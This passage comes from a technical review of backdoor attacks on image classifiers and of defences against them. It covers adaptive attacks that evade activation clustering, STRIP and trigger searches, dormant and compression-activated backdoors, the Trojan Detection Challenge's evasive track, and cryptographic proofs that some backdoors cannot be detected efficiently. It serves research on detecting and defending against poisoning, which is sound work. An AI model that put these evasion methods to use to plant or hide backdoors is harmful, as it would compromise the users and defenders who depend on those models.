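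Metasift's success has limits. On CIFAR-100, it reduced clean accuracy to about 12%, and the attack success rate still reached 68% at the highest poison rate. It also needs the training data, so someone who has only downloaded a finished model cannot use it. On ImageNet-1K, it was tested against only three working attacks. AdvDoor and Narcissus barely worked there even without a defence, succeeding less than 0.1% and less than 2% of the time respectively.

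Some differences between defences may also be noise. When Abad and colleagues repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was mostly stable.

Abad and colleagues also tested three methods that decide whether a model has a backdoor: Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and the newer BAN. These detected successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors on several architectures but missed successful Narcissus ones. The experiment used ten poisoned models, and they describe no clean controls, so we cannot calculate a distinguishing advantage from it.

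### Fixed attacks and default settings

None of the five attacks targeted a particular defence, so a defence's failures are more informative than its successes. A defence that fails against an attack that takes no account of it should do no better against one tailored to it, but a success shows only that it stopped those attacks.

However, Abad and colleagues acknowledge that the default settings probably made several defences look worse than they are. For instance, a defender with enough clean data could have tuned NAD for ImageNet-1K, and would have noticed a clean accuracy of 0.1%. The experiments also cover only images and fewer than a tenth of the defences in the review.

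Metasift's result on ImageNet-1K is the most encouraging in the study, but it also most needs testing against an adaptive attack. Metasift's protection depends on keeping poisoned examples out of the clean subset it selects, and nobody in these experiments tried to make poisoned examples that it would select.

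## Experiments in which poisoned models passed

Abad and colleagues used well-known attacks that were not adapted to the defences. Other researchers picked one sign that a family of defences relies on and built a backdoor that does not show it. Their models often pass tests for that sign with little loss of clean accuracy. But these researchers usually chose the tests themselves, and a test for a different sign often still catches the model.

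### Backdoors that do not form a separate cluster

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the model's activations. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) aimed to violate this assumption in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Their attacker controls only a small part of the training data.

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the network learns to predict the target class from the trigger alone. The strong signal it learns for the trigger separates poisoned examples from the rest of the target class. In the new attacks, some of the triggered training images keep their correct labels. The network's prediction then depends on the rest of the image as well as the trigger, so poisoned examples stay closer to clean ones. This also makes the trigger less reliable, so the attacker uses a stronger version of it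 in the attack than in the training data.

Qi and colleagues built two versions, Adap-Blend, which blends a pattern over the image, and Adap-Patch, which adds small patches. On CIFAR-10, with 150 mislabelled images among 50,000, clean accuracy was 91.6% and 91.5% respectively, compared with 92.0% without poison. The table gives the attack success rate after the defender removed the images each defence flagged and retrained the model. SCAn and SPECTRE are newer methods that also look for separate groups of activations.

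| Defence | *BadNets* patch | Ordinary blended pattern | Adap-Blend | Adap-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 89.0% | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 1.3% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 1.1% | 87.8% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 1.0% | 87.8% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 0.8% | 5.7% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

Activation clustering and SCAn also missed the ordinary blended pattern, so the new design does not explain their failure on Adap-Blend. SPECTRE's results are better evidence of the design's effect, since it found 96.4% of the poisoned images with the ordinary blended pattern but only 6.9% of those in Adap-Blend. For the patches, Qi and colleagues ran a control with the same triggers but without the correctly labelled images. SPECTRE found 94.7% of the poisoned images in the control and none in Adap-Patch. The comparison also favoured the defences, because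 it used the better of each defence's two results, from models trained with and without randomly altered copies of the images.

The attacks did less well in other settings. On German traffic signs, Adap-Patch succeeded only 63.1% of the time, and spectral signatures found 74.4% of its poisoned images but also discarded a quarter of the clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with a different architecture, VGG-16, spectral signatures found more than half of the poisoned images in both attacks. The attacks also depend on a low poison rate, and became much easier to detect with 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150. Adding more correctly labelled images made Adap-Blend harder to detect but cut its success rate from 89.0% with none to 56.5% with the most Qi and colleagues tried.

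Defences that look for other signs had more success. Neural Cleanse's repair cut Adap-Patch's success rate to 2.2%, but left Adap-Blend's at 72.4%. STRIP caught 99.9% of the inputs with Adap-Patch's trigger at a false alarm rate of 10%. When the attacker used a weaker trigger, STRIP caught only 5.3% of triggered inputs, but the attack worked only 25.6% of the time. NAD, which retrains the model using a fine-tuned copy as a guide, reduced the success rates of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch to 9.5% and 19.5%, but also lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

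Tajalli and colleagues' independent measurements, in which Adap-Patch separated the activations least, confirm part of this result.

### Backdoors without overconfident predictions

STRIP works because a poisoned model usually assigns triggered inputs to the target class with almost complete confidence. Peng, Xiong and colleagues (2022) point out in *Label-Smoothed Backdoor Attack* that an attack only needs the target class to score slightly higher than the others.

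Their attacker poisons the training data and also needs enough clean data to train a separate model. Only some of the triggered examples get the target label, so the victim's model learns that the trigger makes the target class likely but not certain. This raises the entropy that STRIP measures. With two classes, a prediction of 60% for the target class has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

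One such trigger is sometimes too weak to be reliable, so the attacker plants four and shows them all together. With all four, the attacks succeeded at least 94.3% of the time across four data sets and three kinds of trigger. Clean accuracy was at most 0.6 points below that of a model backdoored with an ordinary version of the same attack. Both models are backdoored, so this difference does not measure the full loss relative to a clean model.

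The table shows the results for patch triggers. STRIP's threshold allowed 1% false alarms, and Neural Cleanse flags scores above 2.

| Data set | STRIP misses: ordinary attack | STRIP misses: under-confident attack | Neural Cleanse: ordinary attack | Neural Cleanse: under-confident attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0% | 99.6% | 2.20 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 100% | 5.75 | 3.93 |
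| Traffic signs | 0.2% | 98.9% | 5.94 | 3.83 |
| Faces (CelebA) | 0% | 98.8% | 4.77 | 2.16 |

Against the under-confident attacks, STRIP did no better than a detector that flagged 1% of inputs at random, which would miss 99% of triggered ones. On three of the data sets, STRIP had worked well against ordinary triggers. On CIFAR-10, however, it had already missed nearly all of them, although Gao and colleagues had found that it missed none on the same data set. Peng and colleagues explain that some clean images had very low entropy in their model. Keeping false alarms to 1% therefore required a threshold below the entropy of most triggered images.

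Neural Cleanse still flagged the patch version on three of the four data sets. All eight under-confident models with stripe or warping triggers scored below 2, but so did five of the eight ordinary ones. Under-confidence therefore protects a poisoned model well against a test of confidence, but only modestly against a search for small triggers.

### Backdoors that respond only to the exact trigger

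Gradient-based trigger searches rely on approximate triggers partly activating the backdoor. In *Gradient Shaping* (2024), Zhu, Tang and colleagues measured how much noise the triggers of ten existing attacks could tolerate before the backdoor stopped working. Neural Cleanse was better at detecting attacks whose triggers tolerated more noise, and differences in tolerance accounted for about 60% of the variation in detection scores (r² = 0.60).

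The GRASP attack adds training examples that teach the model to ignore patterns that almost match the trigger. The trigger is then like the bottom of a narrow pit in otherwise flat ground. A search for the trigger that takes large steps jumps over the pit, while one that takes small steps is slow and may end up in some other dip. The attacker needs to poison only part of the training data and does not need to know the model or the rest of the data.

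GRASP can strengthen other attacks, so Zhu and colleagues also retested the two attacks above. The table gives AUROC scores on CIFAR-10, first without GRASP and then with it. Pixel is another method that searches for triggers by following gradients.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 79.9% / 54.7% | 85.3% / 60.1% | 91.8% / 80.2% |
| Under-confident backdoor | 66.5% / 55.1% | 72.1% / 58.8% | 81.0% / 63.7% |
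| Adap-Blend | 67.1% / 54.2% | 68.2% / 57.2% | 76.9% / 62.8% |

When attacks used GRASP, Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing, and much smaller steps did not help. Pixel did better, still scoring 80.2% on the patch attack, and K-Arm still scored about 72% against two attacks with inconspicuous triggers. For each attack, Zhu and colleagues trained 24 backdoored models and compared them with 24 clean ones, spread over three data sets and four architectures. With so few models, differences of a few points mean little.

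The reconstructed triggers were also of little use for repairing models. Retraining a model to ignore the trigger found by one search, TABOR, changed the patch attack's success rate by 97.5 points without GRASP and by only 1.5 points with it. Many of the triggers found in GRASP models worked almost as well on clean models, so the searches had probably found natural triggers rather than the planted one.

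Zhu and colleagues found little sign that an abrupt response makes a backdoor fragile when lighting and image quality vary, as they do in the real world. Under a mild change in brightness, the patch attack succeeded 91.2% of the time without GRASP and 90.0% with it. Under reduced contrast, it succeeded more often with GRASP.

Zhu and colleagues' scores without GRASP also provide an independent check on the earlier attacks. Neural Cleanse had more trouble detecting the under-confident backdoor and Adap-Blend than an ordinary patch, but Pixel still caught many of the backdoored models. Activation clustering scored 68.4% on Adap-Blend, whereas Qi and colleagues had found that it removed none of that attack's poisoned images. The two results do not clearly conflict, because Zhu and colleagues used a poison rate of 6%, far above the 0.3% of mislabelled images in the original experiment. They also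 had only ten clean and ten backdoored models for this test, so the score has a standard error of about 12 points.

The results for GRASP come from its creators' tests. A defender might try a search that does not follow gradients, such as DeBackdoor's. An abrupt response could hinder DeBackdoor too, because it needs partly correct triggers to score better than wrong ones.

### A backdoor that waits for the user to adapt the model

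A backdoor can also stay inactive until the user adapts the model. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in visual prompt learning, an efficient way to adapt a large image model, called the backbone, to a new task. The user keeps the weights fixed and trains a border of pixels, called a prompt, to put around every image. Some of the backbone's existing classes are then used to represent the new task's classes.

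BadBone's attacker has far more control than one who only poisons data. They supply the backbone and have both its original training data and images similar to those the user will use. Because they do not control the prompt, they simulate the user's adaptation while training the backbone, so that the backdoor will work with a prompt they have never seen.

With a poisoned ResNet-50 backbone adapted to CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of triggered images, compared with 12.4% for a clean backbone adapted in the same way. The poisoned backbone's success rate was 99.2% on house numbers and 96.9% on satellite images. Before adaptation, when it was still classifying ImageNet photographs, it assigned only 0.10% of triggered images to the target class. A clean backbone had the same rate, which is what we would expect with 1,000 equally common classes if the trigger had no effect.

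In the same test, the clean and backdoored versions of ResNet-50 both misclassified 24.16% of ImageNet images when the trigger was present. For each of the other backbones, the two versions' error rates also matched to two decimal places. But without the trigger, the backdoored ResNet-50 misclassified about 28% of images, so these figures would mean that the trigger made it more accurate. The test may have used the clean model twice by mistake. Somebody should repeat it before others rely on the claim that the backdoor is dormant.

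The backdoored model also lost a noticeable amount of accuracy on the original task. The clean ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images correctly, and the backdoored one 72.0%. The standard error of that difference is about 0.3 points, so a user who knew the clean model's score could easily tell the two apart. On the new task, the backdoored model was more accurate than the clean one, at 91.0% compared with 51.6%, because the attacker had already trained the backbone on similar images.

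Yang and colleagues tried six defences on models adapted to CIFAR-10. Three were detectors, which they ran on six backdoored models, two for each of three backbones:

- Neural Cleanse gave scores from 1.03 to 1.45, so it flagged none of them.
- ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to find ones that a trigger may control, also passed all six.
- MNTD used 50 trained detectors. At least 98% of them flagged the two models built on BiT-M-RN50, a backbone with broader training than the others. At most 6% flagged the two ResNet-18 models, and 2% and 40% flagged the two ResNet-50 models.

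The paper lists no clean adapted models to compare with these six, so we cannot calculate a distinguishing advantage. The missing controls matter most for MNTD, which may have detected the backdoor in the BiT models or may flag every BiT model because it was not trained on that architecture.

The other three defences try to remove the backdoor. After NAD, the attack on ResNet-50 still succeeded 99.1% of the time, and accuracy on the new task fell by about nine points. D-BR did not remove the backdoor and reduced accuracy to 13.9%. CLP, which prunes parts of the network that react too strongly to changes in the input, stopped the attack on ResNet-18, but accuracy fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure, but a clean ResNet-18 adapted in the same way scored only 54.1%. CLP therefore removed both the backdoor and the extra accuracy that the attacker had supplied.

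Yang and colleagues attribute their attack's success against the defences to dormancy, but that does not fit the detection tests, because the detectors examined models that already had their prompts. Only the trigger was missing, as it is in any scan for a backdoor. Help Net Security's news report *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes the scans as taking place before adaptation, but the paper's account of the experiments does not support this. How well these detectors work on the backbone alone is still an open question.

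The attack also depends on the user choosing prompt learning and following the provider's advice on which old class should stand for which new one. The attacker can use images from a different collection if their content is similar. When Yang and colleagues used face photographs to prepare an attack on CIFAR-10, the trigger still worked 79.3% of the time, but accuracy on the new task was 11.5%, so the user would have rejected the model. The attackers ran all these tests themselves, and Help Net Security reports no known case of the attack outside the laboratory.

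### Backdoors woken by compression

Users often compress a model by rounding its weights (quantisation) or deleting its less important parts (pruning). An attacker can also prepare a model whose backdoor becomes active only after compression. In one pruning attack on CIFAR-10, the full model had a clean accuracy of 90.9% and an attack success rate of 0.4%. Pruning half of the model lowered clean accuracy to 81.7% and raised the attack success rate to 99.99%.

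These figures come from a defence paper presented at the CVPR conference in 2026. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, describe a method, LMR, that a user applies before compressing the model. It needs a small set of clean images and has three stages:

1. The defender trains the model to get clean images wrong. Its ordinary knowledge fades faster than the backdoor, so its answers drift towards the target class. The class with the highest average log-probability becomes the suspect.
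2. The defender lowers the suspect class's score on clean images from all other classes, so that a trigger or a rounding error can no longer push it into first place.
3. The defender cuts the connections to the suspect class that changed most during the second stage, then briefly retrains the model.

The second stage works on logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. If z_c is the suspect class's logit, the penalty for each image is

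max(0, z_c − max_{j≠c} z_j + m)

where m is the lead that the best other class should have. The experiments used m = 3. If the suspect class has a logit of 2 and the best other class has 4, the penalty is 2 − 4 + 3 = 1. It disappears once the lead reaches 3. Two further terms in the loss keep the other classes accurate.

The table shows clean accuracy and attack success rate on CIFAR-10, measured after compression. MNP is an older defence that prunes suspicious neurons. In the second attack, the attacker also used a clean model to guide the training.

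| Attack | No defence | MNP | LMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 91.6% / 99.7% | 86.3% / 0.7% | 91.2% / 0.5% |
| Quantisation, guided by a clean model | 93.7% / 99.6% | 87.4% / 1.0% | 91.9% / 0.1% |
| Pruning | 81.7% / 99.99% | 81.5% / 4.7% | 84.1% / 1.5% |

MNP also removed most of the backdoors, so LMR's advantage is mainly in clean accuracy. EFRAP, a specialised defence against quantisation attacks, cut their success rates to 0.6% but left the pruning attack's at 99.4%. LMR also lowered the average success rate of nine ordinary attacks from 96.8% to 0.5%, while clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

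LMR can remove some dormant backdoors without activating them first. The 12 attacks in these experiments did not include BadBone, GRASP, the under-confident backdoors or the attacks by Qi and colleagues, so the results don't show whether LMR works against them. LMR also searches for a single target class, which one version of BadBone lacks because its trigger shifts each image to the next class. LMR's designers chose the tests themselves, as the attacks' designers did.

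### The evasive-trojans contest

In one track of the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, contestants built models with backdoors (also called trojans) that were meant to escape detection. In a later round, other contestants tried to detect models made with one of the best methods. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

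The evasive track ran from July to October 2022, according to CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022). Each team trained 200 backdoored networks to recognise handwritten digits, so the attackers fully controlled training, but the organisers chose the triggers and target classes. The contest's rules page, *Tracks*, required an average attack success rate of at least 97%, so teams could not hide a backdoor by making it weak.

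The rules set no minimum for clean accuracy, but one of the three detectors used for scoring looked for unusual accuracy, so it would flag models that had lost too much. Another applied random triggers and checked whether the model's answers concentrated on one class. The third was MNTD, which the organisers trained on each team's submitted networks together with clean ones. A team's score was the highest AUROC among the three detectors, and the lowest score won.

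| Backdoored networks | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks | 94.1% |
| Organisers' own evasive attack | 73.9% |
| Third place (HRI) | 54.2% |
| Second place (NJUST) | 52.6% |
| First place (Di Tang) | 49.3% |

MNTD did no better than guessing on the winning networks, even though it had trained on examples of them, which makes this a stricter test than most published attacks face. But the scoring was flawed because teams could gain by pushing the other two detectors below 50%, and a defender can turn a detector that scores 20% into one that scores 80% by reversing its answers. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that this makes some of the networks easier to detect than their scores suggest, but say that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own attack after allowing for this flaw.

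For the final round, the organisers trained 1,000 networks, half of them clean and half with backdoors made by the NJUST team's method. Existing detectors did badly, with AUROC scores of 60.3% for Neural Cleanse, 49.8% for MNTD and 49.0% for ABS. The contestants' new detectors did much better, with two teams scoring 100% and a third scoring 99.7%. One of the perfect scores came from Di Tang, the winner of the evasive track.

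The third-placed team, Exness, had won the main detection track with simple summary statistics of each layer's weights and a basic statistical model. IUB, another leading team, applied a neural network directly to the weights. The NJUST method hid the signs that older detectors used but left a clear trace in the weights.

This is the clearest case of outsiders testing a backdoor that its makers had designed to be hard to find, and the outsiders detected it. In the main detection track, the best team also scored 99.98% on the organisers' harder-than-usual backdoors, compared with 73.7% for Neural Cleanse. Passing the existing detectors was therefore poor evidence that the networks would pass a new one.

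The result may not carry over to larger models. The final round used small networks for handwritten digits, all with the same architecture, and contestants could download clean networks of the same type. Someone checking a single downloaded model rarely has clean networks like these. In TrojAI, detectors also did poorly with unfamiliar training settings, and weight analysis did poorly on large models. The contest was also small. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports at most 18 teams in the detection task.

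## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Unlike the evasive-trojans contest, a mathematical proof can cover detectors that nobody has built yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs for backdoors, using a method from cryptography. Cryptographers can't test a cipher against every future codebreaker, so they prove that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be too hard.

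### The distinguishing game

The proofs start from a game between a challenger and a tester:

1. The challenger tosses a coin.
2. If it lands heads, the challenger trains a model honestly. If it lands tails, the challenger makes a backdoored one.
3. The tester examines the model, with either query-only or full access, and guesses how the coin landed.

The tester may know exactly how the attack works, but not the attacker's random choices. If the tester correctly guesses whether a model is backdoored with probability p, the distinguishing advantage (the detection rate minus the false alarm rate) is 2p − 1.

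The tester also has to be efficient. The size of the problem is now set by a number n, such as the length of a secret key in bits. With unlimited running time, the tester could try every key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying a billion billion of them per second would take about ten trillion years. Each extra bit doubles that time but adds very little work for someone who has the key.

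Honest and backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester's advantage shrinks towards zero as n grows. Cryptographers usually also require the advantage to fall eventually below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every higher power of n, and they call an advantage this small negligible. The two kinds of model may still differ a great deal, as long as nobody can find the difference in a reasonable time. The impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues limits the detector's data instead of its computing power.

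An undetectable backdoor preserves clean accuracy, because measuring accuracy is an efficient test and would detect a backdoored model that was noticeably less accurate than an honest one. Undetectability is relative to a particular way of making honest models, since the tester compares the backdoored model with models made that way.

### Hiding a backdoor behind a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor and then sells approvals. It tells each customer how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves the application.

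Their first construction uses digital signatures, which let people check who wrote a message. The signer produces signatures with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check them. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many others.

The backdoored model consists of an ordinary classifier and a signature check. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Otherwise it gives the ordinary classifier's answer.

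Queries cannot reveal this backdoor because the honest and backdoored models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To see a difference, a tester would have to forge a signature. The tester's advantage in telling the models apart therefore cannot exceed the chance of a forgery, which is negligible for a secure signature scheme. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), which is a mild assumption by the standards of cryptography.

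The result applies to any classifier whose inputs are long enough to hold a signature, and it holds against every query-only detector, including DeBackdoor and MNTD. A tester with full access cannot reconstruct the trigger either. The weights reveal the key for checking signatures but not the one for producing them, so the tester cannot feasibly find a single input on which the two models differ. Goldwasser and colleagues call the backdoor "non-replicable" because seeing existing triggered inputs does not help anyone make a new one.

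A tester with full access, however, could detect the backdoor without finding a trigger, because the signature check is part of the network and Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. A tester who recognised the check could reject the model, or keep it and use the check to screen inputs for valid signatures.

### Hiding a direction in random weights

For a backdoor to stay hidden from a defender with full access to the model, the backdoored weights must look like the product of honest training. Goldwasser and colleagues achieved this for networks in which some weights are random numbers even after honest training, because an attacker can hide a pattern in the randomness.

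One example is a network with a single hidden layer. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the input's d numbers, using random weights, and outputs zero if the sum is negative or the sum itself otherwise (a rule called ReLU). The network averages the neurons' outputs and compares the average with a threshold, which is the only part set by training. The weights come from a standard normal distribution in an honest network, but vary slightly more along a secret direction in a backdoored one.

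Telling these two cases apart is the Sparse PCA problem, named after principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The tester gets t samples, each a list of d numbers, and has to decide which distribution they came from:

clean: y ~ N(0, I)

spiked: y ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

In the clean case, the d numbers are independent and each has a variance of 1. In the spiked case, the variance is 1 + θ along the direction v and 1 in every direction perpendicular to v. The direction v is sparse, meaning only k of its d entries are nonzero.

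Suppose that d and t are both 10,000, k is 100 and θ is 0.8. For anyone who knows v, the problem is easy. They measure the variance along v and get about 1.8 instead of 1, with a sampling error of only about 0.014. A tester who does not know v has several options, none of them good:

- They can check each coordinate separately. If the non-zero entries of v are equal in size, the spike raises the variance of 100 coordinates from 1 to 1.008, which is less than the sampling error.
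- They can look for the direction with the most variance, as spectral signatures does. But with this many coordinates, pure noise has a direction with a measured variance of about 4, so 1.8 does not stand out.
- They can try every possible set of 100 coordinates. This would work in principle, but there are more than 10²⁴¹ sets.

The hardness assumption is that no efficient algorithm does fundamentally better. Choudhary and colleagues state it for k = ⌊d^α⌋, where α is at most ½, and for θ much smaller than

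k√(log d ÷ t)

In the example this bound is about 3. Under these conditions, they assume that every efficient tester's advantage shrinks to zero as d grows.

The evidence for the assumption comes from the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people are friends. Someone may then pick a secret group, the planted clique, and make all its members friends with each other. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can detect such a group if it has far fewer than √10,000 = 100 members. Nobody has proved that this problem or Sparse PCA is hard, but an efficient test for Sparse PCA would give an efficient test for planted cliques, so Sparse PCA is hard if detecting planted cliques is.

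In the undetectability proof, each hidden neuron's weights are one sample, so a test that could recognise the backdoored network would also solve Sparse PCA. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of v to the input, which makes the neurons' totals vary more. ReLU sets negative totals to zero and keeps positive ones, so more variation raises the average output. If the standard deviation of the totals rises from 1 to 2, the average output rises from 0.40 to 0.80, which can push it over the threshold.

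Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for random Fourier features, an older learning method that uses cosines instead of ReLU. The backdoor's security depends on certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) being hard to solve, an assumption that much quantum-resistant cryptography also relies on. The attacker runs the honest algorithm on the customer's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. A customer could verify every step of the training and still miss the backdoor, unless they also checked where the random numbers came from.

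These results create a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a classifier has no adversarial examples. If a training method produced such classifiers but also allowed an undetectable backdoor, an attacker could produce a classifier in which every input had an adversarial example, and no efficient test could distinguish it from a classifier that had none.

Both full-access constructions are limited to networks with one hidden layer of random weights, while practical networks have many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. These backdoors are also easy to copy, because anyone who has both a triggered input and the original can subtract one from the other to get the key.

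### Obfuscated networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) removed the restriction to random weights by changing what counts as an honest model. Here, an honest provider trains a network in any way they like and then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that it computes the same thing but nobody can understand how. Providers might do this to protect trade secrets or private training data.

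The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that makes any two programs of the same size look alike if they give the same output on every input. The backdoored network looks like an honest obfuscated one, even to someone with full access to it, and the backdoor is non-replicable. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Choudhary and colleagues note that this kind of obfuscation is still impractical. An obfuscated network would also be conspicuous on a site where everybody else publishes ordinary weights.

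| Construction | Honest models it imitates | Tester's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues: signatures | any classifier | queries only | one-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: random Fourier features | one hidden layer, random weights | full | lattice problems are hard |
| Goldwasser and colleagues: random ReLU network | one hidden layer, random weights | full | planted clique is hard |
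| Kalavasis and colleagues | any network, after obfuscation | full | one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

### From random weights to trained classifiers

None of these full-access results covers a classifier trained in the usual way and published with its ordinary weights. Choudhary and colleagues set out to fill this gap. This is difficult because trained weights do not come from any known distribution, so the backdoored model has no obvious honest distribution to match.

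They create one by adding random noise. Take a clean pre-trained classifier and add normally distributed noise to some of the weights in its last layers. This noisy copy is the clean reference. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise, plus a small extra component along a secret sparse direction. The proof that nobody can tell them apart has five premises:

1. Sparse PCA is hard under the conditions above.
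2. The attack meets those conditions. Here θ is the variance of the extra component divided by the variance of the noise, and t is the number of altered weight columns in a layer (each column feeds one neuron).
3. The original classifier is rarely close to undecided. On nearly all inputs, the score of its top class leads the others by at least some margin γ.
4. The noise changes each class's score by less than γ/2.
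5. Whether a model has a backdoor depends only on the answers it gives.

Under premises 3 and 4, the noise hardly ever changes an answer. The top class's score falls by less than γ/2 and the second-highest rises by less than γ/2, so the top class stays ahead. By premise 5, the noisy copy is then as clean as the original, so a detector that flags it raises a false alarm.

Premises 1 and 2 rule out an efficient test that separates the backdoored model from the noisy copy. If such a test existed, someone could use it to solve a Sparse PCA problem by scaling the samples, adding them to the columns of a pre-trained classifier and running the test on the result. Clean samples would produce exactly the noisy copy, and spiked samples would produce exactly the backdoored model. Knowing the original weights does not help the tester, because the person solving the Sparse PCA problem knows them too.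 If the attack alters several layers, the proof replaces them one at a time, and the tester's total advantage is at most the sum of the advantages for each layer.

Choudhary and colleagues then tested the attack on three architectures and three data sets. The table shows the loss of clean accuracy in percentage points, the attack success rate, and the distinguishing advantage of three detectors. ConvNet is a small convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer.

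| Data set | Network | Accuracy lost | Attack success rate | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 6.1 | 99.5% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 8.5 | 93.5% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 0.2 | 99.6% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | ConvNet | 5.9 | 75.5% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 9.1 | 80.4% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
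| House numbers | ViT | 1.4 | 95.5% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Traffic signs | ConvNet | 7.9 | 75.0% | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 7.0 | 60.8% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Traffic signs | ViT | 0.4 | 70.8% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 but was less reliable elsewhere. Choudhary and colleagues summarise the accuracy loss as 1.5 to 8.5 points, although their full results range from 0.2 to 9.1. The mean advantage of the three detectors was 0.12. The trigger also affected clean models, so some of the attack's success does not depend on the backdoor. For example, a clean ConvNet put 28.6% of triggered house numbers in the target class.

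The detectors behind the mean of 0.12 performed differently. Each advantage in the table comes from only ten backdoored and ten reference models, and Choudhary and colleagues ignore its sign, so even a detector that guessed would usually score above zero. With the sign included, Neural Cleanse averages −0.01, no better than guessing. FeatureRE flagged all the models or none in eight of the nine settings. UNICORN flagged 28 of the 90 backdoored models and 15 of the 90 reference models, an advantage of 0.14. That is more than twice its standard error of about 0.06, so UNICORN may be detecting a real difference.

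### Does the proof cover the models in the experiments?

The comparison with a noisy copy is the most debated part of the argument. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the noisy copy does not have naturally occurring weights. Honest publishers do not normally add such noise, so a detector that flagged every model with signs of it would catch the backdoored ones and raise false alarms only on models that hardly anyone publishes. The paper's own extension to trained networks rests on a conjecture.

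Choudhary and colleagues reply that the reference model only has to be clean, even if it does not resemble models from ordinary training, and that a model that gives the same answers as a clean one is clean. A sound detector must therefore accept the noisy copy as clean, and if it cannot tell the backdoored model from the copy, it must accept the backdoored model too. They compare this to how cryptographers prove impossibility by constructing a counterexample.

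The reply works against a detector meant to classify every possible model correctly. It is less convincing for a website that screens uploads, because the site could refuse noisy models with little inconvenience to honest publishers. The experiments do not show whether the noise is noticeable, because they compare backdoored models only with other noisy ones. The noisy copies also give only approximately the same answers as the originals, agreeing on 97.2% to 99.97% of test images, depending on the network and data set.

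Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof relies on ReLU, which many modern networks have replaced with smoother functions. This matters less for undetectability, because the Sparse PCA argument concerns only the distribution of the weights. Choudhary and colleagues use ReLU to show that the signal passes from one altered layer to the next and that the noise leaves the answers unchanged. In their ResNet-18 and ViT models, the attack altered only one layer.

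A bigger problem is that the guarantee is asymptotic. The theorem shows that the advantage shrinks to zero as layers get wider, but not how fast, so it gives no bound on the advantage for a layer of width 384 or 4,096. Choudhary and colleagues explain that nobody can give a rate without a more precise version of the planted clique conjecture. They also acknowledge that the guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures, where the advantage is negligible.

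The models they tested are also far outside the range in which Sparse PCA is supposed to be hard. For ViT on CIFAR-10, the layer's width d is 384, the secret direction has k = 19 non-zero entries, and the attack alters t = 10 columns. Premise 2 requires θ to be much smaller than

19 × √(log 384 ÷ 10) ≈ 15

For ViT, Choudhary and colleagues report that θ was at least 337 times k, or about 6,400. They argue that this is compatible with the theorem because the ratio of θ to k does not increase systematically with width. But the theorem requires θ to become tiny compared with the bound, and results from three architectures cannot show what happens in the limit.

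The tester in the proof has the original weights, and at this size could use them to find the backdoor. Subtracting them would leave ten columns of noise plus the secret component. In units of the noise variance, the noise contributes about 384 to a column's squared length, and the secret component about 6,400 on average. Most of the columns would therefore lie almost along the same line, which ordinary principal component analysis would find. A real defender may not have the original weights, so these models could still be hard to catch in practice, though the evidence for that comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

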